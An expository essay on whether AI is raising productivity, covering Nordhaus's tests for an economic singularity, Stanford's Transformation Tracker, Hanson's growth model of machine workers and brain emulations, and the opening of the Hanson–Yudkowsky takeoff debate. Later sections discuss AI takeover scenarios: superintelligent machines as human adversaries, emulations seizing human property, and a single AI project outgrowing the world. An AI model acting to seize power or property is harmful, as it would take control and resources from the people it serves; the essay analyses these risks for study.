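In February 2026 Brynjolfsson wrote in the Financial Times that the AI productivity take-off was "finally visible". The Bureau of Labor Statistics had just cut its estimate of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while output had kept growing at a healthy pace. Ma reports that Brynjolfsson calculated productivity growth of about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the 1.4% average of the past decade. Brynjolfsson thought the economy was moving from the investment phase of the J-curve to a "harvest phase", but he cautioned that confirming a trend would take several more periods of sustained growth.

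The Economist put productivity growth in 2025 at about 1.9%, slightly below the long-run average. To estimate AI's contribution, it noted that the share of working hours in which people used generative AI rose from 4.1% in late 2024 to 5.7% in mid-2025, and that studies of real workplaces find productivity gains of 15–30% from using it. An extra 1.6% of hours, each 15–30% more productive, adds roughly 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points to productivity growth. The Economist considers this estimate too generous because it assumes that workers put all the time they save to good use.

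The official figures partly support both sides. BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) first put productivity growth from the fourth quarter of 2024 to the fourth quarter of 2025 at 2.8%, while the annual averages, reported by CME Group, showed growth of 2.2%. BLS later lowered these figures to 2.5% and 2.1%, according to Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4*. Brynjolfsson's estimate is therefore close to the fourth-quarter figure but well above the annual average. The annual average grew faster in 2024, by 3.0%, which is stronger evidence against a take-off in 2025. Growth has since stayed in the same range. It was 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Growth in that quarter alone was 3.6% at an annualised rate, but this figure is preliminary, and BLS had just revised its second-quarter figure from 1.4%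 to 2.1%.

A harder challenge came from Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* is mainly about a slowdown in hours worked, but as a separate check it cites total factor productivity (TFP) adjusted for utilization, meaning how hard firms work their existing staff and equipment. A half-idle office that gets busy again produces more per paid hour without any new technology. The San Francisco Fed's TFP series that removes this effect grew 0.07% over the year to the first quarter of 2026, while labour productivity grew about 2.5%.

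These two numbers are consistent because labour productivity also rises when each hour of work has more capital behind it, when the workforce becomes more skilled, or when firms use existing resources more intensively. The San Francisco Fed's *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* attributes 1.3 percentage points of labour productivity growth since early 2023 to capital investment and utilization, nearly double their contribution between 2005 and 2022. The bank's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) concludes that the gains so far reflect better tools for workers rather than a broader advance.

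The 0.07% figure does not necessarily refute Brynjolfsson. It covers one noisy year, and the J-curve predicts weak measured TFP while firms are investing in know-how that statisticians don't record. But the J-curve explains the figure only if firms are still in that investment phase, so it can't also support the claim that the harvest phase has begun.

The CSIS article mainly argues for a rival explanation of the rise in labour productivity, which is that firms kept too many workers in 2020 and 2021 while they waited for demand to recover, and later let the surplus run down. Output then grew at its old pace with far fewer added hours. In the internet boom, by contrast, output growth rose from about 3% a year to about 5%. Comparing industries, CSIS found that none of six measures of AI exposure, including one based on about two million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, predicted where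 hours growth slowed after 2022 or where productivity accelerated. The degree to which an industry had kept surplus workers did predict where hours growth slowed.

That comparison is the best evidence against an AI boom in the data so far, but the industry productivity figures stop in 2024, before most firms had tried AI agents that carry out long tasks by themselves. The newer evidence is mixed. In October 2026, the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* reported that productivity in that sector had grown much faster than usual since generative AI appeared. But faster growth in one sector doesn't raise national productivity growth much. If the sector produces a twentieth of output and its productivity growth rises by ten percentage points, national productivity growth rises by half a point.

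In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve Board economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that AI has had a small effect on aggregate productivity so far, and that the recent pickup probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI. A few case studies have convinced Syverson (2026), Brynjolfsson's co-author on the J-curve, that AI raises productivity in particular businesses, but for the economy as a whole, he writes, "we do not yet know for sure".

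This debate is about whether AI is yet raising productivity as the internet did, and growth of 2% or 3% a year is no sign of takeoff. Labour's low share of output fits the automation models better. The Tribune reports that it was 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Nordhaus tells economists to watch for a rising capital share, among other signs. But by his account labour's share has been falling since about 1980, long before AI could explain it.

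## Nordhaus's test for an economic singularity

William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate known mainly for his work on climate economics, searched the American national accounts for early signs of growth that accelerates without limit. He circulated his paper through the National Bureau of Economic Research in September 2015, revised it in January 2017 and published it in the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics* in 2021. He took the word "singularity" from computer scientists and futurists and defined it as growth above 20% a year, which doubles output in under four years.

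### Why fast computers are not enough

The case for a singularity usually starts from computing power. By Nordhaus's figures, the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year between 1940 and 2014. Writers such as Moravec and Kurzweil extrapolate from this trend to predict that computers will match and then surpass the human brain. Nordhaus accepts that computing costs have fallen this way but denies that the decline implies anything about the economy as a whole. He argues that consumers "cannot eat the electronic output" of their phones, and that producing almost anything takes labour, energy and materials, which he calls "stuff".

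Computers that take 2% of spending and get 10% better each year add only 0.2 percentage points to annual growth. Whether they add more later depends on whether that share rises or falls as computers get cheaper. That in turn depends on how easily consumers and firms can replace other goods and inputs with information.

A simple example for consumers is an economy with two products: information, whose productivity grows 10% a year, and handicrafts, whose productivity never grows. If the elasticity of substitution between them is below one, people buy only a little more information as it gets cheaper. Handicrafts then take up a growing share of spending, and growth fades towards zero, which is the Baumol effect. With an elasticity of 1.25, the share spent on information instead rises by about 2.5% a year, so a 2% share becomes 2.6% after a decade. That shift raises consumption growth by just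 0.06 percentage points over the decade. The share of American spending that went to computers followed almost exactly this path after 2000.

Consumer spending can't produce a singularity even if people eventually spend everything on information, because growth would level off at 10% a year, the rate at which the information sector improves. In 2015 Nordhaus counted this as a possible route to a singularity, but in the 2017 revision he ruled it out and called it "growth euphoria".

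### The supply-side model

Substitution by firms is more powerful, because information capital (computers, software and the like) helps to produce more information capital. Nordhaus writes output as

Y = F(A × K, L)

where K is information capital, A is its productivity, and L stands for labour and every other input. Labour grows at a rate n. A grows at a constant rate h, and nothing else in the economy improves. People save a fraction s of output, which becomes new capital, and a fraction δ of the existing capital wears out each year. Growth accounting then gives

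growth of Y = α × (h + growth of K) + (1 − α) × n

where α is capital's share of income and K grows at the rate s × (Y/K) − δ. The outcome depends on what happens to α as effective capital, A × K, outgrows labour.

If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is exactly one, α stays constant, and output and capital settle at a common growth rate of n + h × α/(1 − α). With h at 10% and α at one third, that is 5% a year on top of workforce growth.

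If the elasticity is below one, α shrinks towards zero and growth falls to n. Income per person stops rising, however fast computers improve.

If the elasticity is above one, α climbs towards one. Output becomes nearly proportional to effective capital, so Y = c × A × K for some constant c, and each unit of capital produces c × A units of output. That amount grows at the rate h. Setting α to one in the growth equation gives

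growth of Y = h − δ + s × (Y/K)

and since Y/K keeps growing exponentially, so does the growth rate itself.

Suppose a unit of capital produces half a unit of output a year, people save 20% of output, and 5% of capital wears out each year. If A grows at h = 10% a year, output initially grows 15% a year. After seven years A has doubled, so a unit of capital produces a whole unit of output and growth is 25%. Growth reaches 45% after fourteen years and 85% after twenty-one.

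This explosion is slightly less extreme than the hyperbola that Roodman fitted to world history, because output stays finite on every date. It also differs from Good's intelligence explosion, since no machine in the model does research and A improves at a constant 10%. The acceleration comes entirely from saving and from replacing labour with capital. Tests based on this model therefore measure whether machines are taking over production, and they would not detect a feedback loop inside AI research until its products had spread through the economy.

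The result surprised Nordhaus so much that he simulated it to check that it was not a mistake and would not take millennia to appear. He held labour constant, let A rise 10% a year and set the elasticity at 1.25. Growth exceeds 200% a year, the top of his chart, after about 70 years. With slower growth in effective capital, the singularity still comes, but much later.

Wages also grow explosively. Nordhaus describes workers as getting crumbs from "increasingly huge mountains of cake". At this elasticity, wages grow four fifths as fast as output per worker, so workers get much richer while their share of income shrinks.

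That favorable result for wages assumes that all workers are alike. If computers are perfect substitutes for unskilled workers only, unskilled wages fall in step with the price of computers while skilled wages soar. Nordhaus cites the "lightning calculators" of the nineteenth century, people such as John D. Rockefeller who could add several columns of figures at once. Employers paid a premium for them until mechanical calculators ended the demand. Computers could instead replace skilled workers such as doctors and professors. Everyone would then end up doing the work that computers couldn't do, and wages would be more equal.

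### The results on American data

The model implies that several statistics should move in a particular direction before growth takes off. The table gives the results from the 2017 revision, first for the consumer test and then for the six production tests.

| Test | Data | Verdict | Time until 20% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does spending shift towards goods that get cheaper? | Across up to 89 types of consumption, 1929–2012, spending shares tended to fall with prices | Negative | – |
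| 1. Is the elasticity between capital and labour above one? | Close to one, and too uncertain to tell | Ambiguous | – |
| 2. Is productivity growth rising? | TFP growth peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Negative | – |
| 3. Is capital's share of income rising? | Up about 0.2 points a year since 1990 and nearly 0.5 since 2000 | Positive | About 100 years, give or take 20 |
| 4. Is capital rising ever faster relative to output? | The ratio fell 0.5% a year in 1960–90, 1.2% in the 1990s and 0.2% in 2000–12 | Negative | – |
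| 5. Is information capital a rising share of all capital? | Up from 4.6% in 1960 to 10.1% in 2012 | Positive | Over 100 years |
| 6. Is productivity accelerating outside the IT industries, as it would if statisticians were missing gains in IT? | No general acceleration in 1987–2014 | Negative | – |

From this Nordhaus concluded that "the Singularity is not near", a play on the title of Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*.

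The results of the consumer test vary widely by product. Between 1990 and 2012, internet services' share of spending rose quickly as they got cheaper, but video equipment's share fell even though its price dropped more. The evidence on elasticity is also mixed. From 1929 to 2015, firms spent a growing share of their investment on information capital as it got cheaper, which implies an elasticity above one, but the estimate for computers and communications equipment since 2000 is only 0.6.

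Nordhaus's date of 2100 comes mostly from test 3. In his simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital's share passes 80%. Capital's share was about 40% in 2015. If it rises by 0.47 points a year, it will reach 80% in 85 years, in 2100. At the slower pace since 1990, about 0.2 points a year, it would take 200 years, until about 2215.

A straight-line projection of capital's share fits Nordhaus's own model poorly, though. With an elasticity of 1.25, labour's share can fall from 60% to 20% only if output per worker rises 243-fold, which would take growth of nearly 7% a year from 2015 to 2100. The model also fits the recent past poorly. Under the same formula, the seven-point rise in capital's share between 2000 and 2015 should have come with a rise of nearly 75% in output per worker, but output per hour rose by about a third. Either firms replace workers with machines more easily than Nordhaus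 assumed, which would bring the threshold closer, or something else raised capital's share. He leaves the cause open, but notes that some analysts attribute much of the increase to mismeasurement or housing.

### Is Silicon Valley's output missing from the statistics?

In Test 6, Nordhaus responds to a claim by Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, that a productivity explosion was already under way in Silicon Valley but "we don't have a good way to measure it". For example, the camera in an iPhone 6 cost about $20 to make and did the work of a separate camera costing $100 to $200. Varian estimated that people were taking twenty times as many photos. Nordhaus puts the unrecorded benefit of those extra photos at roughly $25 billion a year in 2015.

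Nordhaus replies that businesses bought 77% of IT goods and services in 2002, so any unrecorded improvement in those should show up in the businesses' measured productivity. If an airline's software is much better than the statistics imply, the airline will fly more passengers with what look like the same inputs, and its measured productivity will jump. Nordhaus looked for such jumps in industry data. Only the computer and electronics industry stood out, with productivity growth of almost 8% a year, and even that growth slowed after 2000.

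This argument is convincing for business purchases but less so for consumer purchases. Consumers' IT purchases come to about 2.5% of GDP, and Nordhaus supposes, as an upper bound, that statisticians understate the productivity growth of these products by 10% a year. He calculates that aggregate growth would then be understated by 0.025 percentage points a year, which "hardly makes a dent". But 10% of 2.5% is 0.25 percentage points, ten times his figure. That is not negligible, since it is about a seventh of the fall in American labour productivity growth after 2004, but it is far too small to hide a singularity.

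### What changed by 2021

The 2015 paper also tested whether the prices of capital goods were falling at an increasing rate and whether wage growth was accelerating. By 2017, Nordhaus had replaced these with tests of elasticity and mismeasurement, and he kept that list in 2021.

The opening pages of the published version, reprinted in the blog post *Professor Nordhaus* (2024), still put the fall in the cost of computing at 53% a year. Nordhaus now calls his conclusion "tentative" and adds that the tests "can give early warning signs". In 2017 he wrote that quantum computing could make computation essentially free, but the 2021 text instead cites a Google estimate of speeds 100 million times higher. The files in Nordhaus (2021), *Data and Code for: Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, include the simulation spreadsheet from the 2017 revision, last modified in October 2016, and productivity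 data from September 2019. So the 80% threshold probably still rests on the original simulation, while the productivity figures are newer.

### Rival superintelligences

Unusually for a growth economist, Nordhaus also considers what superintelligent machines might do to people. He compares them to machine guns, tanks and nuclear weapons, which gave their first owners an advantage only until the technology spread. He expects the builders of a superintelligence to soon face military, commercial and political rivals, and he counts the machines themselves among their adversaries.

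Nordhaus thinks it would be "super-naïve" to rely on Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids robots to harm people. A single unethical designer could leave the laws out, and that would probably start an arms race among superintelligent powers. Protecting humans from machines might then be the one human occupation certain to survive, and he suggests that it could take much more than the 5% of output he says goes to defence. His model includes none of this, has no probability of disaster, and gives nobody the choice to slow down.

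Under the checks on origin described earlier, Nordhaus's question came from outside economics. He cites Good, Moravec, Kurzweil and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and warns economists that this part of his paper will resemble science fiction. He uses Solow's and Baumol's tools, published the paper in a leading economics journal, and declared no financial conflict of interest.

### Would the tests give any warning?

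Nordhaus says the takeover by capital "will flash warning signals" in time for people to prepare. In an online discussion of Nordhaus, one reader noted that he seems to acknowledge existential risk, but doubted that trends outside AI are very informative. Another agreed and thought Nordhaus had missed the point, because if AI improves itself rapidly once it crosses some threshold, data from before the threshold can't contain any hint of this.

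The objection is right about the date. Nordhaus's simulation produces warning signals because it holds the elasticity at 1.25 and lets A improve smoothly, so capital's share rises slowly for decades before growth takes off. Technologists expect the elasticity to change once machines go from helping with some tasks to doing all of them. Nordhaus draws this distinction in his reply to readers who think AI is just more automation. He writes that labour productivity doubles when a plane needs one pilot instead of two, but becomes infinite when it needs none. But data on planes with one or two pilots can't be used to predict when planes will need none. Extrapolating to 2100 assumes that machines will replace people about as easily over the next eighty years as they did over the last fifteen.

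Even a gradual change might show up late in the data. In their draft *Is Software Eating the World?*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) explain why income shares lag behind the spread of AI. As in the productivity J-curve, firms have to reorganise first, so for a time capital's share understates how far AI will eventually replace labour. When a firm rents AI through the cloud, national accountants record it as an ordinary purchase, though economists would count it as using capital, so the statistics miss much of the AI capital used outside the software industry. Official price indexes also understate how fast AI is getting cheaper. And a few frontier companies do most of the investing, so a change in the national figures may reflect only them.

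The tests are still useful. If machines replaced most workers, output, wages and capital's share of income would have to change, and the tests would show it. They are better for detecting an acceleration that has started than for forecasting one.

### The Transformation Tracker

Nordhaus hoped that others would keep "a running scoreboard", and Brynjolfsson's group at Stanford began one in June 2026. When the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) launched its AI indicators, Brynjolfsson warned that "We cannot afford to rely on anecdotes or lagging indicators of AI's effects". But one of the lab's indicator pages, *Tracking the economic singularity*, uses only direct measures of economic impact and avoids those the lab describes as more leading and speculative. The lab first called it the Takeoff Tracker and had renamed it the Transformation Tracker by July.

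The lab kept three of Nordhaus's tests: productivity growth, capital's share of income, and information capital's share of all capital. It dropped the elasticity because timely, consistent estimates are hard to maintain, and unmeasured productivity because nobody publishes regular figures for it, though the lab plans to add some of its own.

It dropped the capital-output ratio because it isn't clear which way the ratio should move. Nordhaus's equations support that decision. Near the singularity each machine produces ever more output, so the number of machines per unit of output falls. The ratio rises only if statisticians count a computer as two when its quality doubles, and even then it approaches a ceiling. A falling ratio, which Nordhaus scored as evidence against a singularity, can therefore be consistent with one.

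The lab added output growth, labour productivity, energy use, and real interest rates. Real interest rates should rise if people expect to be much richer. The lab also added the share of each dollar spent on a product that goes to owners of capital across the whole supply chain. If that share reached 100%, machines would be making machines with no human labour.

To grade an indicator, the lab fits a straight trend to its history, usually from 1997 to 2019. It then simulates thousands of paths that fluctuate around the trend's 2010 level, and checks where the latest one-year average falls among them. At or above the 95th percentile the evidence for a transformation is "strong", from the 80th to the 95th it is "mild", and at or below the 20th it is "contradictory". Everything else is "neutral". The update of 1 July 2026 gave these readings:

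| Grade | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong (2) | Capital's share of income; software and R&D as a share of private business capital |
| Mild (4) | Real interest rates; information equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and R&D capital; electricity generation |
| Neutral (6) | Output growth; TFP growth; labour productivity growth; capital's share along the supply chain for electronics; the highest such share in any industry; energy consumption |

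The Stanford Digital Economy Lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". Only the rating for real interest rates has changed since the version it published in June, moving from neutral to mild.

The two strong readings are weaker evidence than they appear. The lab compares today's figures with their 2010 level, not with the level the old trend would have reached by now, so a series that keeps rising at its old pace will eventually count as strong evidence. The lab does this on purpose, because it regards a persistent trend as evidence in itself. But its notes on both strong indicators describe a continuing historical upward trend, with no break since AI arrived. Three of the six positive grades also overlap, because they measure information capital in slightly different ways. Output, TFP and labour productivity, which explosive growth would have to raise by definition, are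 still neutral.

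## Robin Hanson's model of an economy with machine intelligence

Seventeen years before Nordhaus asked how fast firms were replacing workers with ever cheaper computers, Hanson asked what would happen once a computer could do a worker's whole job. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, which he circulated in 1998 and later revised, he changed the Solow-Swan growth model as little as he could to allow for such a computer. Machines had mostly raised wages so far, but some famous economists expected them to lower wages eventually, and Hanson wanted one model that produced both results.

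### The growth model

Output in the simplest version is

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

where A is general technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, including education and training. The exponents measure how much each input matters. If α is 0.25, then 1% more labour raises output by 0.25%. Hanson assumed that the three exponents add up to less than one, so that doubling every input less than doubles output. This keeps growth steady instead of explosive.

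Machine intelligence enters through labour:

L = H + U

In Hanson's model, H is human labour and U is the labour of machines intelligent enough to replace people. Ordinary computers make workers more productive, while a unit of U does a worker's job. Both kinds of machine have the same price P, which falls at a steady rate. Population and technology grow at fixed rates, whatever happens to output.

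A machine's earnings have to cover both interest and the machine's loss of value, so its owner needs yearly earnings equal to its price multiplied by the sum of the interest rate and the rate at which the price is falling. If computer prices halve every two years, they fall at a continuous rate of about 35% a year. With interest at 5%, a machine that costs $1 million must then earn almost $400,000 a year, and nobody will build one to replace a worker who earns $50,000. Six years later the same machine costs $125,000 and needs to earn about $50,000. From then on firms build machine workers, and competition keeps human wages in line with the cost of the machines, so wages also halve every two years.

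Until then, wages rise in step with output per person, and cheaper computers help raise both. The turning point comes when the machines become cheap enough, and it requires no new invention.

### A worked case

Hanson's formula for steady growth is

growth of output = (growth of A + α̃ × growth of population + γ̃ × fall in computer prices) / (1 − β − γ̃)

Before machine intelligence, α̃ equals α and γ̃ equals γ. Afterwards, α̃ is zero and γ̃ is α + γ, because firms can now manufacture labour as they do computers. Hanson set α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. He assumed that population grows 1.5% a year and technology 1%, and that computer prices halve every two years.

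| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Population | 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.4 | 0 |
| Computer prices | 0.02 × 34.7 = 0.7 | 0.27 × 34.7 = 9.4 |
| Sum | 2.1 | 10.4 |
| Divide by | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| Growth of output, % a year | 4.3 | 45 |
| Doubling time | 16 years | 18 months |

The sum rises fivefold because labour, which used to grow as slowly as the population, now gets cheaper as fast as computers do. The divisor halves because extra output can now buy more workers as well as more equipment, and those workers produce more output. The number of machine workers grows by about 80% a year, faster than output, so output per worker falls.

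Hanson calls his numbers conservative, and in some respects they are. Raising the three exponents by a fifth cuts the doubling time to less than six months. In another version of his model, technology improves with experience ("learning by doing"), and growth accelerates without limit once machines have taken over 4% of labour's role.

But the tenfold jump depends heavily on the assumption that computer prices keep halving every two years. If prices stopped falling once computers made up most of the workforce, the same formula would give growth of 4.3% a year, no faster than before. If prices halved every four years, growth would be about 25%. Most of the acceleration therefore comes from the trend in computing costs that technologists like to extrapolate, rather than from the growth theory behind the equation.

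Hanson defended the result by pointing to his work on growth modes. An early version of that work gave a median date of about 2025 for the economy to switch to doubling every one or two years. That date has passed without such a switch.

### Taking over jobs one at a time

In the simplest version of Hanson's model, machines become able to do every human job at once. His second version has a continuous range of jobs, ranked by how much better people are at them than computers. Computers do the jobs where the human advantage is smallest, and people do the rest. As computers get cheaper, they take over jobs where the human advantage is larger.

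Each job makes the others more valuable, so when a computer takes over one job, everyone in the remaining human jobs becomes more productive. In a job where people and computers are equally cost-effective, a person's wage equals the cost of a computer's labour multiplied by the human advantage in that job. Wages can keep rising as long as people move to jobs where their advantage is much bigger. Once the advantage stops growing, wages fall nearly as fast as computer prices.

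Hanson calculates that computers could go from doing a quarter of job types to doing three quarters in four years if the human advantage over computers is three times as large in the job at the 75th percentile as in the job at the 25th. He assumes that output per person is already growing 22% a year, but even at an ordinary 3% the shift would take only about six years.

In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), Hanson compared machines taking over human tasks to a rising sea. Machine tasks are under water, human tasks are on dry land, and falling machine prices raise the water level. If much of the land is a plateau, a small rise floods a huge number of jobs. He expected a plateau if the first cheap intelligent machines were copies of human brains, since their strengths and weaknesses would be close to ours. People might still keep some tasks. If some customers insist on human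 servants, so that people keep a fifth of labour's original role, wages rise with output again, and the economy doubles every 27 months instead of every 18.

### What fast growth requires of investors

Earlier in 1998, Hanson had been more doubtful about fast growth. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, he used the supply of and demand for investment to work out what a new technology would have to do to speed up the whole economy.

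Savers supply the capital. People who expect to be richer later want a larger reward for putting off spending, so

return that savers require = 3% + growth of consumption per person

The 3% is the rate at which people discount the future, which Hanson derived from an evolutionary argument. A child shares half of a parent's genes, so a parent should value resources the child will have a generation later half as much as resources available now. A discount rate of 3% a year halves a value in 23 years, roughly one generation. The demand for capital comes from the projects that technology makes possible. Investors receive only part of what a project produces, because others copy it, and Hanson somewhat arbitrarily set the investors' share at half.

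These assumptions determine how growth depends on the share of all capital that society uses to make more capital. The first row below is Hanson's estimate for 1995, and the others follow from his equations. (His printed formula for growth contains an algebra slip, so these figures use the equations behind it.)

| Share of capital used to make more capital | Growth of consumption per person | Return that savers require |
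|---|---|---|
| 34% | 2% | 5% |
| 40% | 5% | 8% |
| 45% | 13% | 16% |
| 49% | 77% | 80% |

Investors keep one half of the return, and growth changes slowly until the share gets near that half, then rises sharply. A technology can push the economy that far only by raising the return on the worst project that anyone still funds. Improving the best projects isn't enough, because hardly anyone owns the right to a future project. For example, nobody could reserve the market for PC operating systems, so rivals raced to be first. Firms enter such races as soon as they expect an ordinary return, and so lose the extra profit they could have made by waiting.

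Bottlenecks are the other obstacle. Even if generating electricity cost nothing, consumers would still pay for delivery, which makes up most of the price. Hanson concluded that a single technology was unlikely to cause very fast growth quickly, though the slow accumulation of all technologies might produce it by about 2150.

That date comes from a straight line through a few estimates of past saving. In a comment accompanying a reprint of the essay, Bostrom objected that only three of the data points were usable. Hanson agreed that the extrapolation was problematic and said he had moved on to fitting exponential curves.

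The two papers are compatible if machine intelligence, unlike most technologies, improves nearly every project. In 2008 Hanson argued that it would, because about two thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages. Radical nanotechnology, by contrast, would mainly cheapen manufacturing, which was under 10% of American output. But under the growth model's savings equation, investors would need a return of nearly 50% for output to grow 45% a year, and they would have to invest about three quarters of output, counting education, compared with about 40% before.

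### Workers who can be copied

The growth model covers any machine that can replace a worker, but Hanson has mostly had in mind whole-brain emulation, which means scanning a particular person's brain and running a computer model that behaves as that person would. He had already worked out the economics of emulation in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), an article for the Extropians' magazine, *Extropy*.

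Hanson's example is a contract lawyer who exists as an emulation. An investor offers to lend the money for a copy of her, which the copy would repay from her wages. The lawyer agrees if she thinks the copy would still find life worth living. Other emulated lawyers may refuse such offers, but a few willing ones are enough to drive pay down, because they keep making copies until it reaches the lowest wage that any of them will accept. Many of the original lawyers lose their jobs, and a large fraction of the remaining lawyers are copies of one person.

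Investors would also look for people who value life even when it is hard, since they are the most likely to repay. Hanson therefore expected these values to spread quickly. He didn't expect emulations to become as poor as possible, because a lineage that wasted money on too many copies would eventually lose out to one that invested well.

Hanson opposed delaying the technology. Computers would keep getting cheaper during the delay, so the first few emulations could copy themselves more quickly and take nearly all the jobs. If governments had to step in, he preferred a tax on copies to a ban.

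He expanded this into a book, *The Age of Em* (2016), which calls the emulations "ems". In its scenario, once about a thousand scanned people compete for jobs, almost all wages fall to no more than about four times the cost of renting the hardware an em runs on. Most ems are short-lived copies who finish a task and then end or retire. Ordinary people can't earn wages, but they own much of the capital and live like comfortable retirees. The world economy doubles about every month, and the era lasts a year or two.

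*The Age of Em* gives two arguments for a monthly doubling, neither based on the 1998 growth model, which gave eighteen months. One is the historical pattern of growth modes. The other concerns factories, in a passage that Caplan quotes in *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*. Some 3D printers can print half of their own parts in about three days. If the other half took equally long, a printer could copy itself in a week, and if it took ten times as long, in five weeks.

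Bryan Caplan, an economist in Hanson's department, called the monthly doubling the book's "single craziest claim". He thought zoning, regulation, natural resources and location would slow growth long before it reached that rate, and said he would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's growth rate. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that people could have made the same argument before farming and before industry, and that a city or country that removed the obstacles might quickly dominate the rest. Caplan answered in *The Age of Em: Reply to Robin* that monthly doubling would require overcoming "an accelerating series of bottlenecks", not just some of them. He put the chance that ems would cause monthly doubling at one in a million at most.

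Odds of one in a million are hard to justify for an economy that could manufacture workers, but Caplan's objection to the printers is sound, because a printer that copies itself still needs materials, energy, land and permits. Hanson had listed all of these as bottlenecks in 1998. Ems would remove the shortage of labour, but not necessarily these other bottlenecks. Caplan also doubted that Hanson could find any empirical growth economist "with no prior affiliation with futurism or science fiction" who considered the prediction plausible.

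### Slavery and property

Hanson's growth model treats machines as a quantity of labour. It does not account for machines deceiving their owners, pursuing their own aims or seizing property. It also leaves out politics and the invention of new kinds of jobs.

The model also doesn't determine who owns the machines. When a reader asked why he had assumed slavery for sentient beings, Hanson replied, "I did not assume machine slavery" (*Re: Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, 1998). Investors have to recover the cost of a machine from what it earns, and growth is the same whether they own the machine or have lent it money. But ownership matters a great deal for people. In the worked case, a worker with no capital loses seven eighths of his wage in six years, while output grows about fifteenfold. People as a group get rich only if they keep a roughly constant share of the capital,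 which Hanson assumes rather than derives.

Caplan (2016) expected a large majority of ems to be "effectively slaves with little human personality". He reasoned that most people wouldn't regard ems as human, so the law wouldn't either, and that the people who made them would choose the most obedient brains. In reply, Hanson's *The Future of Slavery* reviewed the economics of slavery and distinguished full control of a slave, with pain as the main threat, from looser arrangements such as debt. Hanson argued that full control suits rowing a galley or picking cotton but works badly in complex jobs, where motivation matters more, and that debt would suit most ems. He added in *Caplan Debate Status* that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first ems would come from volunteers who expected decent treatment, unless people were killed for their scans.

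Caplan thought the research on motivation was irrelevant because it studies workers who can quit. His counterexample was Stalin's nuclear scientists, who did highly complex work in fear of execution. This single case shows that terror and difficult work can go together. Hanson's historical review was also hasty. In *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (2016), Bradley Hansen objected that some of its statements were "simply wrong". For instance, Hanson had put slaves at about 10% of the population of the American South, when in 1860 they were about a third.

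Much of the book depends on who is right in this dispute. Caplan checked five random pages and judged 80% of the claims wrong. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson calculated that the same verdicts made 63% wrong, and he attributed half of the disagreements to Caplan's belief that ems would be like robots.

Whether or not ems are slaves, they might take what humans own. Hanson hopes they would rely on the same laws, banks and courts as people do, and so would be reluctant to undermine them, much as workers today don't rob retirees. Caplan noted that ems would live through millennia in one human year. If each generation of ems had a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the chance in a single human year would be about 40%. The 0.5% is invented, but any small risk that recurs in each generation would add up quickly in human time. Hanson replied that he had offered "a reasonable hope", not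 a guarantee, and that he could say little about what would happen after the first year or two. This is weak support for the claim that humans will be rich.

Bostrom had raised the same problem in 1998. He wrote that after superintelligence arrived, it might be impossible to enforce property rights, and there might no longer be many competing agents. Hanson was relatively confident that many competing agents would remain, because he doubted that early breakthroughs would lead quickly to more advanced ones.

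### Would emulation come first?

Hanson expected brain emulation to arrive before human-level AI because he thought copying a brain requires much less understanding than designing a mind. He had worked in AI research, and he asked researchers with at least twenty years in the field how far it had moved towards human-level ability over the past twenty years. They typically answered 5% to 10% of the way, and at that rate AI would need another two to four centuries. In *The Age of Em* he therefore expected AI to be less than halfway to human level when ems arrived. He acknowledged that some technologists found the book not strange enough because they expected AI to come first.

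The technologists look right so far. AI systems now write software and carry out long tasks by themselves, while nobody has emulated a human brain. The growth model still applies, since a machine worker of any design counts as U. The book's conclusions are weaker, because Hanson inferred how ems would work, organise and bargain from their being copies of people. His reassurance about property is weaker too, because he expected ems to spare humans partly out of social ties that an AI not copied from a human brain might not have. In a footnote to the 1994 article, Hanson did extend his warning against treating uploads as property to any AI "capable of wanting to revolt".

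## Argument from historical cases: the 2008 takeoff debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

In his growth model, Hanson assumes that many owners compete to build machine workers, so no single owner pulls far ahead. In November 2008 he defended that assumption against Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who thought one project might outgrow the rest of the world. They argued in posts on Overcoming Bias, a blog they then shared. Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, wrote two guest posts on brain emulation, and James Miller, an economist at Smith College, wrote one. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange with later material. Yudkowsky's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, published the book.

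### Local or economy-wide

Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and would change the world more than almost anything before it. Hanson also expected rapid change, since his growth modes implied an economy that doubles in a week to a month.

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether the takeoff would be local or economy-wide. In an economy-wide takeoff, many firms and machines improve one another's products, and growth speeds up nearly everywhere. In a local takeoff, a small team and its AI improve the AI until it is more powerful than everyone else combined. Yudkowsky called this "foom" and meant that it would take weeks or hours. Hanson saw a less than 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he thought Yudkowsky's estimate was above 10%.

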